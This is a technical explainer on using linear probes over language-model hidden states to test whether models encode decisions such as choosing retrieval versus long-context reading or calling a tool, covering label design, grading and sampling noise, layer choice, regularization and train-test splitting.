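# Linear probes as a test of whether a language model's hidden states encode a decision

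## What a linear probe is and what it can show about a decision

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network, to test whether some property is present there in an easily readable form. Early probing work on language models looked for properties of the text, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers can also use probes to study decisions. On each request, a model that can search the web or open a long file either does so or doesn't, and a probe can test whether the activations just before that point already differ between the two cases. Even when a probe is accurate, it is hard to establish what that shows about the decision.

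### Retrieve, or read the whole document

Suppose a language model has to answer a question about a document of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model takes as input.) It can do this in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks out a few passages that match the question, and the model receives only those. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), a comparison from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, split documents into 300-word chunks and by default gave the model the best five, a total of 1,500 words. In long-context answering (LC), the model receives the whole document.

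LC costs far more than retrieval because providers charge by the token. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on the choice between the two, puts one LC pass over 100,000 tokens at 2.8 US cents. At the same rate, a retrieval prompt of 2,600 tokens costs less than a tenth of a cent.

Spending more on LC usually improves accuracy somewhat. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested two small OpenAI models on 162 questions about the manuals of three workshop machines. LC got 73.1% of answers right, against 65.4% for the better of two RAG set-ups, and cost 26 times as much per question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes the same trade-off as the general pattern. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built from full-length novels, is an exception. It found no advantage for LC because the books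 reached the limits of the models' input windows. In the 2024 comparison, RAG and LC gave identical answers, right or wrong, on 63% of questions, so the extra spending on LC gained nothing on those.

The choice between LC and RAG matters for a minority of questions, and the better option depends a good deal on the type of question. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier benchmarks that LC is good at comparisons and at reasoning that needs a view of the whole text, though models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. RAG is better at looking up facts and indicating when the document has no answer. The 2024 comparison sorted the questions on which RAG failed. Some took several steps, with each search depending on the last result. Others were too general or too convoluted to search for, or asked about something the text never states outright. For example, if a long story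 about a space voyage doesn't mention the shadow behind the spaceship where it reveals the shadow's cause, RAG has no passage to retrieve for the question "What caused the shadow behind the spaceship?"

### Hidden states

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is a hidden state. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer adds something to the hidden states it receives. Barez and colleagues write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

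$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the hidden states after layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, and its output is added to the hidden states to give $h'_\ell$. The MLP, a small network, then transforms $h'_\ell$ at each position separately.

In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts that hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If the model's next output is its choice between RAG and LC, the last token is an obvious place to look for that choice.

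### The probe as a formula

For a choice between two options the probe is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe has one weight in *w* for each of the *d* numbers in the hidden state *h*, plus a single offset *b*. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and *b*, and uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the total into a probability *p* that the label is LC. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is high on examples labelled LC and low on examples labelled RAG, while the language model and its hidden states stay fixed.

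The probe predicts LC when *w·h + b* is above zero. The points where *w·h + b* equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if *h* has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for a real model.

Here is a made-up case with two-number hidden states for four questions, and a probe with *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0:

| Question | Hidden state | Better option | *w·h + b* | *p* |
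|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | LC | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | (4, 3) | LC | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | (1, 2) | RAG | −1 | 0.27 |
| D | (3, 4) | RAG | −1 | 0.27 |

The difference between the two numbers separates the options perfectly, but neither number is enough on its own. When the questions are sorted by either number, the better options alternate. The probe's boundary is the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal. Doubling the weights to (2, −2) leaves that line in place and only makes the probe more confident, with *p* at 0.88 and 0.12.

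Take a fifth question, which was not used in training, with hidden state (5, 3.5). Its score is 1.5, so *p* is 0.82 and the probe predicts LC. Checking whether LC gives the better answer is a fair test of the probe. Performance on the training examples would not be a test, because a boundary can fit them whatever their labels are. In a plane, a line can split any three points, however they are labeled, unless the points lie on one line. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can generally do this for *d* + 1 points. With hidden states of 2,000 numbers and a few hundred questions, some boundary will fit even labels chosen by coin flips.

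### Where probing came from

The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Its experiments used image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell at almost every layer, reaching 31% near the end, although training directly pushes only the last layer toward linear separability. In an untrained digit-recognition network, the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a layer can make a property easier to read without having learned anything about it.

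Probing is now routine, and researchers often train a probe for every layer and sometimes for every token position too. They disagree about how simple a probe should be, because a powerful one may learn to solve the task by itself. For that reason, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear probes and small neural networks. The paper treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims.

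### Concepts as directions

A flat boundary only works if the model places hidden states with the property on one side and those without it on the other. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models often do this by representing a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. How far a hidden state extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An early hint came in 2013 from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". More recently, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a plane that separates true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as the claim that Rome is the capital of France. The paper suggests that training would produce such a plane because false statements cluster in text, so a model that tracks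 whether the text so far is true can better predict the rest.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 5 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis says that models represent every concept linearly. It has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for current language models. The weak version says that some concepts are linear. It is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, concept and dataset. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation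 that holds in some settings. None of this shows that a model represents the choice between RAG and LC as a direction, so that has to be tested.

### Four meanings of "the model encodes the decision"

Chen and colleagues chose linear probes on the grounds that "linear separability implies explicit encoding in the representation". Whether it does depends on what "encoding" is supposed to mean, and there are at least four candidates:

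- The information is present in the hidden state.
- A linear readout can reach it.
- It lies along a direction distinct from those of other variables.
- The model uses it to produce its output.

On its own, a linear probe tests whether a decision can be read from a model's hidden states with a linear function. If the probe succeeds on unseen examples, the hidden states must contain information about the decision. If it fails, they may still contain that information in a form the probe can't read. Neither result shows whether the model represents the decision separately from other information or uses that representation.

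Saying that a hidden state contains information about the right decision is a weak claim, because processing never adds information about the input, so the state can't contain more than the prompt did. The information may also be hard to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person reading it wouldn't recognize the lion in time to escape. Information can also be present when a linear probe can't read it. If the toy example is relabeled so that A and D are the LC questions and B and C are the RAG ones, each label is on a diagonal of the rectangle formed by the four points. No straight line separates the two labels, although a lookup table would still get all four points right.

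Being readable by a linear probe is a stronger property than being decodable by some method. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store many features when at most *k* are active at a time. The number grows in proportion to *k* if any decoding method is allowed, but roughly with the square of *k* if the decoding must be linear. A probe's result also depends heavily on the wording of the label. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes scored 62–75% when they had to tell black pieces from white ones, and 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. A low score for a probe of "LC is better" could likewise mean that the model encodes the distinction in slightly different terms.

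Distinctness concerns which other variables the probe might pick up. Each hidden state in the toy example is the sum of two parts. One part stores the decision (+1 for LC, −1 for RAG) along (1, 0), and the other stores document length (1, 3, 2 and 4 for A, B, C and D) along (1, 1). Garg and colleagues call vectors like (1, 0) and (1, 1) representation vectors, and the weights *w* a probe vector. The probe (1, −1) reads the decision without any effect from length because its product with the length vector is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. This works even though the two representation vectors aren't at right angles to each other.

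Now suppose that the LC questions had come with documents of length 3 and 4, and the RAG questions with documents of length 1 and 2. A probe that used only the second number, the length, would also reach 100% accuracy without using the decision variable at all. Distinguishing the two probes would require examples in which a long document goes with RAG or a short one with LC.

Most people want to know whether the model uses the information a probe reads, and testing this requires an experiment that changes the hidden state and observes the output. In practice, a probe can read information that has little effect on the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear readouts often recovered a concept's category from Qwen3 14B's hidden states with reasonable accuracy, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.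 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for a truth probe: the features that line up best with the probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. In the running example, a hidden state could contain good evidence that LC would give the better answer while the model still picks RAG.

Adding the probe's own weights to the hidden state can change other variables along with the decision. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a displacement of the hidden state are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. If we multiply a coordinate of the hidden state by ten, a displacement along it grows tenfold, while the matching weight has to shrink to a tenth to keep the probe's output the same. In the toy example, adding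 the probe's weights, (1, −1), to a hidden state raises the decision variable by 2 but also lowers the length variable by 1, so any change in the output could be due to either. Adding (1, 0) would change only the decision variable, but the trained probe does not supply that vector.

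## Choosing the label: the best option, the model's choice, or the model's need

A probe learns to predict the label attached to its training examples, so the choice of label limits what the probe can show. Researchers who study decisions have used three kinds of label. The ideal label is the option that gave the better answer, the own-choice label is the option the model picked, and the necessity label is whether the model needed outside help.

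### Three definitions

For the ideal label, let *U*(LC) and *U*(RAG) be the expected quality of the two answers to a given question about a given document. Chen and colleagues define

$$y_{\text{ideal}} = \begin{cases} \text{LC} & \text{if } U(\text{LC}) > U(\text{RAG}) \\ \text{RAG} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ties go to RAG because it is cheaper. The paper proves that no rule gives better answers, and that any rule with equally good answers costs at least as much. This is because the rule picks the better option whenever there is one, and sending a tied question to LC would raise the cost without improving the answer. But the rule ignores the size of the gain, so it labels a question LC even when LC's answer is only slightly better and costs much more.

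The own-choice label needs no grading. For routing, it is whichever of RAG and LC the model names. For a model *f* that can call a tool on question *x*, it is

$$a_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f \text{ calls the tool} \\ 0 & \text{if } f \text{ answers directly} \end{cases}$$

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, recorded whether the model called a tool under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. The label is therefore 1 exactly when the most probable token is the one that opens a tool call.

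Their necessity label comes from running the same model *N* times without the tool:

$$n_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f \text{ answers } x \text{ correctly in all } N \text{ runs} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They used *N* = 10 at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at zero there is no randomness.) Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used a simpler version equivalent to *N* = 1. They forced the model to answer without tools and labelled the task by whether the model failed.

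If a probe predicts the own-choice label on unseen questions, the hidden states carry information about what the model is about to do, whether or not that choice is the best one. The probe is nearly guaranteed to succeed at the last layer when the choice is the next token, because the model computes its token scores from the final hidden state with a linear map. Success in earlier layers is more informative. A probe for necessity tests whether the hidden states carry information about the model's reliability.

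The ideal label depends on how two answers turn out, and a model other than the one being probed can write those answers. Chen and colleagues probed two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, but took the labels from answers by the much larger Qwen3-235B. Their probe therefore tested whether a small model's hidden states predict what works for a large one.

### Needing help and benefiting from it

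A necessity label can't stand in for an ideal label, because a model may need help and get nothing from it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, keep the two apart. They score each answer from 0 to 1, once without the tool and once with it. A model needs the tool if its score without it falls below an acceptable level, and the tool's utility is

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{no tool}}(x)$$

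A model that already scores 1 can't gain anything, but one that scores 0 might gain a full point or nothing. Wu and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 entities from real chat logs with and without web search. Without search it fell short on 350 of them, and searching improved only 154 of those (44%). Searching also worsened 48 of the 150 descriptions that were already good. Overall, 58% of the answers stayed in the same grade, but the grades were coarse. The middle one ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so an answer could improve a lot and still count as unchanged.

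The ideal label is a utility label, since it depends on the sign of *U*(LC) − *U*(RAG). A necessity label would be useless for choosing between LC and RAG. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote the 2,326 questions in *LaRA*, a benchmark based on novels, academic papers and financial statements, so that a model can't answer them from memory. If they succeeded, nearly every question has a necessity label of 1, which leaves a probe little to separate.

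### Labels that annotators fix in advance

Much earlier work on tool use gave each question one label for all models. Human annotators or a strong language model decided whether the question called for a tool. A shared label is reasonable in clear-cut cases, such as reporting today's weather, which requires a tool for any model, or paraphrasing a paragraph, which no model needs a tool to do.

Between the extremes, the need for a tool depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues gave the same 4,000 arithmetic problems to four models. By their definition, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator on 14% of the problems and Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B needed one on 52%. The two models' labels must therefore differ on at least 38% of the problems, and on those problems any label shared by both models is wrong for one of them.

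Sun and colleagues use both kinds of label in one benchmark. They set three difficulty levels, from products like 235 × 48 to trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented entities that no model could have read about. For the probe, they labeled tasks by whether each model failed them, so a task from the easy level can still be labeled "tool needed".

Another weakness of fixed labels is that they depend only on the text of the request, so a classifier with no access to the model may predict them too. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the fixed label was which tool a request called for, and a sentence encoder given only the request predicted it about as well as the hidden states did.

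### How a tie changes the label

The appendix to Chen and colleagues includes a question about why Stella, a character in a story, repeatedly thinks that her father will "kill" Miles. The reference answer is that Miles, who had already been expelled from several schools, has now been expelled again, and that the father, who has high expectations, will be furious. The retrieved passages mentioned an expulsion and the father's anger. From these, the RAG answer was that Miles was expelled and that his father would punish him severely. The LC answer added that this was another expulsion and that the father would be disappointed as well as angry.

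Chen and colleagues' rubric runs from 1 (wrong) to 4 (fully correct). LC scored 4 and RAG scored 3, so the ideal label is LC. If the same two answers were graded only as right or wrong, both would be right because both give the main reason, and the tie would make the ideal label RAG. A probe that predicted LC here would therefore be correct under the four-point rubric but wrong under right-or-wrong grading.

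Ties and near-ties are common enough for the tie-breaking rule to matter. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, RAG and LC scored within 10 points of each other, out of 100, on 70% of questions. If a question is labeled LC only when LC scores strictly higher, a 100-point scale can produce LC labels from differences too small to notice. Most of those questions would be ties if answers were scored only as right or wrong, and so would be labeled RAG.

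### The same question with another model or retriever

The ideal label also depends on which model answers. Chen and colleagues report how often a router that always picks RAG agrees with the ideal label, which equals RAG's share of the labels. On LaRA, that share is 82% when Qwen3-1.7B answers and 66% when Qwen3-235B does, both without reasoning first. At least 16% of the questions therefore have different ideal labels for the two models. When Qwen3-235B does reason first, RAG's share falls to 60%.

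Part of the reason is that weak models handle long inputs badly. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 2.13 points with LC and 2.70 with RAG, while Qwen3-235B averaged 3.46 and 3.32. Two-thirds of the large model's labels were still RAG, because ties go to RAG. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in an older set of models. With documents of about 128,000 tokens, RAG beat LC by 38 percentage points on Mistral-Nemo-12B, whereas LC generally won on the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o. Averaged over all their models, LC led by 2.4 points at 32,000 tokens but trailed by 3.7 at 128,000.

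The retriever matters as well. LongBench-v2 is a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, graded right or wrong. Chen and colleagues ran it with 5, 7 and 10 retrieved passages. These are their results without reasoning, with one row for Qwen3-8B added for comparison:

| Answering model | Passages kept | RAG correct | LC correct | Ideal label RAG | Ideal label LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
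| Qwen3-235B | 5 | 42% | 46% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 46% | 47% | 46% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 48% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 36% | 40% | 67% | 33% |

RAG's share of the labels for Qwen3-235B rises from 40% to 50% as the retriever keeps more passages. This is expected, since more passages leave fewer facts missing.

However, the published tie rule can't have produced these label shares. On a right-or-wrong scale, LC is strictly better only if it is right and RAG is wrong, so under that rule its share of the labels can't be larger than the share of questions it gets right. With five passages, LC is right on 46% of questions but has 60% of the labels, and the other two Qwen3-235B rows also exceed this limit. The figures must therefore leave ties out.

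Labeling ties as RAG instead of dropping them makes the baseline much harder for a probe to beat. With five passages, LC's accuracy is 4 percentage points higher than RAG's. If LC also wins 60% of the questions where exactly one option is right, those questions are about 20% of the total, with 12% going to LC and 8% to RAG. The other 80% or so are ties. Labeling them RAG raises RAG's share of the labels from 40% to 88%, so always guessing RAG would be right 88% of the time.

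Leaving out ties explains only part of the table. Qwen3-8B is right more often with LC than with RAG, so without ties, more than half of its labels should be LC, but only 33% are. Either ties were handled differently for different models, or the labels are based on scores that aren't in the table. Anyone who reuses these labels would need to recompute them from the individual answers.

Hidden states can also contain only part of the information that determines the ideal label. The input to Chen and colleagues' router includes the question, the document's title, type, length and opening lines, the retrieval settings and the name of the answering model, but not the passages the retriever will return. When the label depends on whether the retriever happens to return useful passages, a probe can't recover it from the hidden state, however good the model's judgment is.

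### Noise from grading

Even with the model and retriever fixed, the label depends on the grader, and automatic word-matching is a crude one. In an example from Li and colleagues, the answer to a question was a person's name. A model that gave the name in a correct full sentence scored 0.29 out of 1 on F1, a measure of word overlap, because of the extra words. If RAG had replied with the bare name and LC with the sentence, the label would have been RAG because of phrasing, even though both answers were correct.

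Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and report high agreement with human ratings, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Wu and colleagues checked their own grader on only 100 human-rated items, most of which fell in one class, and acknowledge that this is weak evidence of its reliability in general.

A language model used as a grader may measure something other than correctness. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared such a grader with exact matching of the final answer. The two methods differed by 13 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 10.3 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The paper attributes the gap to the grader rewarding good explanations, and recommends building labels from whichever measure fits the intended use.

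An ideal label depends on comparing two grades, so an error in either grade can flip it. Chen and colleagues show the grader both answers side by side and ask for two scores and a separate verdict of A, B or tie. The scores therefore aren't independent, and the verdict may not match them, since a grader could give both answers a 4 and still prefer one.

### Noise from sampling

The ideal label depends on each option's expected quality, but a single answer from each option is only one draw. Suppose that on some question RAG and LC each have a 70% chance of being right, independently. Their expected quality is equal, so the label should be RAG. With one draw from each, LC is right and RAG is wrong 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and the question gets the label LC by luck.

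*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) identifies this problem in routing between models and finds that labels from repeated sampling produce more stable routers. With repeated sampling, though, the tie rule needs to change so that LC has to win by some margin. In the example above, ten draws from each option make exact ties rare, and LC comes out strictly ahead about 40% of the time, so without a margin the extra draws make the label worse.

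Picking the better answer in hindsight also inflates the apparent value of having two options. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026; a different Chen) compared sampling one model three times per question with calling three different models once each. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was practically the same. Much of the apparent benefit of matching each question to the option that suits it can therefore come from having a second try.

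Necessity labels already use repeated runs, but the requirement that all of them succeed brings its own noise. If a model has a chance *p* of answering correctly in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets the label "not needed" is

$$P(n_f(x) = 0) = p^N$$

For a question with *p* = 0.95, this is 77% at *N* = 5, 60% at *N* = 10 and 46% at *N* = 15. At *N* = 10, two labels for the same question would agree only 52% of the time, and even a probe that read *p* perfectly would predict the label correctly for only 60% of such questions. Increasing *N* doesn't solve this, because any question with *p* below 1 is eventually labelled as needing the tool.

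Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on their four models, using the arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. These are the average shares of questions labelled as needing a tool:

| Setting | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| *N* = 5, temperature 0.7 | 22.5% | 26.2% |
| *N* = 10, temperature 0.7 | 28.2% | 32.0% |
| *N* = 15, temperature 0.7 | 31.4% | 34.7% |
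| *N* = 10, temperature 0.5 | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| *N* = 10, temperature 0.9 | 28.4% | 33.3% |

Temperature matters little on TruthfulQA and somewhat more on arithmetic, while the number of runs matters on both. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their qualitative findings don't depend on these settings. That may be right for the gap they report between what models need and what they do, but some comparisons between models change with the number of runs. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B needs the tool least often of the four models at *N* = 5 (20.0%) and most often at *N* = 15 (33.3%).

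## Extracting hidden states and fitting the probe

Once each example has a label, the remaining work is to record a hidden state for it and fit a classifier to the results. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a recipe that covers most of the choices. The examples were 444 programming tasks, and the label was whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt passed the tests. Di Cicco ran the model over each prompt, saved the hidden state at the last prompt token before the model wrote any code, and fitted a logistic probe to those vectors. On unseen tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.881. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

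### Layer and token position

Di Cicco saved only layers 29 to 36 of the model's 36, reasoning that abstract properties tend to become easier to separate with depth. Scores peaked at layer 30 and then fell slightly, which Di Cicco attributes to the final layers shifting toward predicting the next token. But the differences were tiny, with every saved layer scoring between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation.

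Another option is to join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. Sun and colleagues did this for their tool-necessity probe, and on all six of their models it beat the better of the middle layer and the last layer alone by 0.024 to 0.033 AUROC. However, a joined probe can't show where in the network the information is.

A probe for a decision usually uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Averaging hidden states over all tokens suits a property of a whole passage. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose averages for its truthfulness probes after comparing them with the last token. Averaging makes less sense for a question about a long document, because a 50-token question that comes with 100,000 tokens of text makes up only 0.05% of the average.

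Researchers can also probe a model partway through its written reasoning or at the end. They can get the hidden states at every position by running the model once over the prompt and the saved reasoning.

### Scaling and regularization

Some coordinates of a hidden state have a much wider range than others. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, and a coordinate with a wide range needs only a small weight, so without scaling the fit would favor it even if it were no more informative. Di Cicco therefore subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation, computing both from the training examples alone. Including the test examples would let information about them into the fit. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, avoided this issue with layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state by its own mean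 and spread.

Di Cicco then used principal component analysis to keep only the directions that account for 95% of the variation in the hidden states. With 355 training tasks, this reduces the 2,560 dimensions to at most 354. This step could also discard information about the decision if the hidden states vary little along the direction that encodes it.

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses the weights by solving

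$$\min_{w,b}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 or 0 for the two labels and $p_i$ is the probe's probability for example *i*. The first part punishes confident mistakes and the second punishes large weights. Without the second part, a probe that already separates the training examples could reduce its loss forever by doubling its weights. (Software often asks for *C* = 1/λ instead.)

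The value of λ often matters little. Sun and colleagues tried six values from 1 to 100,000, and the score for Qwen3-14B stayed between 0.947 and 0.957. They measured these scores on the test tasks, which should not be used to choose λ, but changing λ from their default of 10,000 to 1,000 changes no model's score by more than 0.007.

When one label is rare, the fit can also give each class equal total weight. Sun and Kazakov (2026) did this in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, where they probed whether the output of one tool call supplied an argument for a later one. It did in 286 of their 1,129 pairs of calls.

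### Other ways to choose the boundary

Two alternatives to logistic regression compute the weights directly from the class means, μ. The difference of means uses

$$w = \mu_{\text{LC}} - \mu_{\text{RAG}}$$

and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{LC}} - \mu_{\text{RAG}})$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together among examples with the same label. LDA gives little weight to directions in which such examples already differ a lot.

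In the version of the toy example where LC questions came with documents of length 3 and 4, and RAG questions with documents of length 1 and 2, the hidden states are (4, 3) and (5, 4) for LC, and (0, 1) and (1, 2) for RAG. The difference of means is (4, 2), which mostly measures length. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty gives a direction close to (3, 1), which also mostly measures length. Both methods separate the four training examples, but they misclassify a long document that suits RAG, at (3, 4), and a short one that suits LC, at (2, 1).

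LDA does better because length varies within each class and the decision doesn't. Σ has no inverse here, so we add 0.01 to its diagonal. LDA then gives weights in the direction (1, −0.89), close to the ideal (1, −1), and classifies both new examples correctly. In practice, Σ is hard to estimate from a few hundred examples because it has 42 billion entries for 204,800 features.

The difference of means needs no iterative fitting, so it is convenient for comparing many layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used it for that reason to compare 32 layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared how well all three linear methods generalized across domains on Llama-3.3-70B, and chose logistic regression.

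A small neural network can also learn curved boundaries. Sun and Kazakov's network scored 0.866, and their linear probe scored 0.869. Kim and Lee compared the two methods on identifying the language of a sentence. In five of their six models, the average accuracies differed by no more than 0.5 percentage points, but in GPT-OSS-20B the network reached 89.9% and the linear probe 85.5%. Fitting both is an easy way to check whether a linear probe does poorly because the boundary is curved.

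### Why a perfect fit on the training data proves nothing

Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 counts the labelings that a flat boundary can produce. Suppose *n* points in *d* dimensions are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The number of ways a hyperplane can divide them into two labeled groups is

$$L(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The *n* points have $2^n$ possible labelings. When *n* is at most *d* + 1, the sum covers every binomial coefficient and *L* equals $2^n$, so a hyperplane can fit any labels on that many points. Learning theorists call this limit of *d* + 1 points the VC dimension of linear classifiers, as Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev note in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025). For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. In the toy example, the two missing labelings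 put A and D on one side and B and C on the other. When *n* reaches 2(*d* + 1), a hyperplane can still produce half of all labelings.

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 5,120 numbers each. Joined together, they make 204,800 features, and Sun and colleagues had 900 training tasks, or about 228 features for every task. (Their own count is 209,920, because they include the vectors that enter the first layer.)

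The remaining test is the probe's score on unseen examples. Sun and Kazakov's probe had 10,240 features for 1,129 pairs, and its AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.869. When they shuffled the labels and refitted the probe 500 times, the held-out AUROC averaged 0.491 and never exceeded 0.565. A useful probe can be trained on few examples. Sun and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-14B scored 0.882 on 2,250 test tasks after training on only 90 tasks, and 0.957 after training on all 900.

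### Keeping related examples together

Held-out examples are a fair test only if they aren't near copies of the training examples. Suppose a benchmark asks ten questions about each of 50 novels, and the better option is usually the same for all questions on one novel, perhaps because the novel is too long for the answering model to handle. A random 80/20 split puts about eight of each novel's ten questions in the training set. The probe can then learn to recognize the novel and repeat its usual label. Assigning whole novels to either training or testing prevents this.

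Other kinds of data can also leak between the training and test sets. Sun and Kazakov's pairs came from 105 customer-service conversations. They trained on 104 conversations at a time and tested on the remaining one, because splitting within a conversation would leak its context into the test set. For the same reason, they resampled whole conversations to estimate uncertainty, and got a 95% interval of 0.801 to 0.930, which is wide for more than a thousand pairs. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) used several reasoning traces per question and kept each question's traces on the same side of the split. Di Cicco used one attempt per task, so the problem didn't arise.

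Splitting by document still tests the probe only on the kind of material it was trained on. Sun and colleagues went further and trained on only three of the five task types in each category. The trade-off between accuracy and tool calls stayed close to the original, but they measured it on all five types, including the three used in training.

### Reading a decision or reading text back

Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe for the model's choice may therefore succeed only because the model is about to name the choice. At later positions, the choice may already be in the text, and the probe can succeed by detecting information carried over from that text.

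Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this with synthetic puzzles that have several named candidates and one right answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers trained a small classifier that matches a hidden state against a vector for each candidate, and used it to predict the final answer at different points:

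| Position of the hidden state | Final answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8% |
| 16 tokens before the conclusion first names the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

The peak in accuracy just before the answer could mark the moment of decision or reflect the next word. To tell these apart, Han and colleagues looked at 353 solutions in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token before the wrong candidate, they could predict that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% and 24.0%. In Qwen3.5-4B, the pattern held at every layer they tested from layer 20 up, not only the last.

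They also report a counterexample in which Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions and its final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate mentioned. That experiment used a different model and task, and a classifier that could use all the reasoning so far, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an actual decision to act, in which Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. For a version of the model trained to output its choice immediately, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 at the last prompt token. Mendi and Bent interpret this as a sign of a direct decision, but a high score is expected there because the choice was the very next token.

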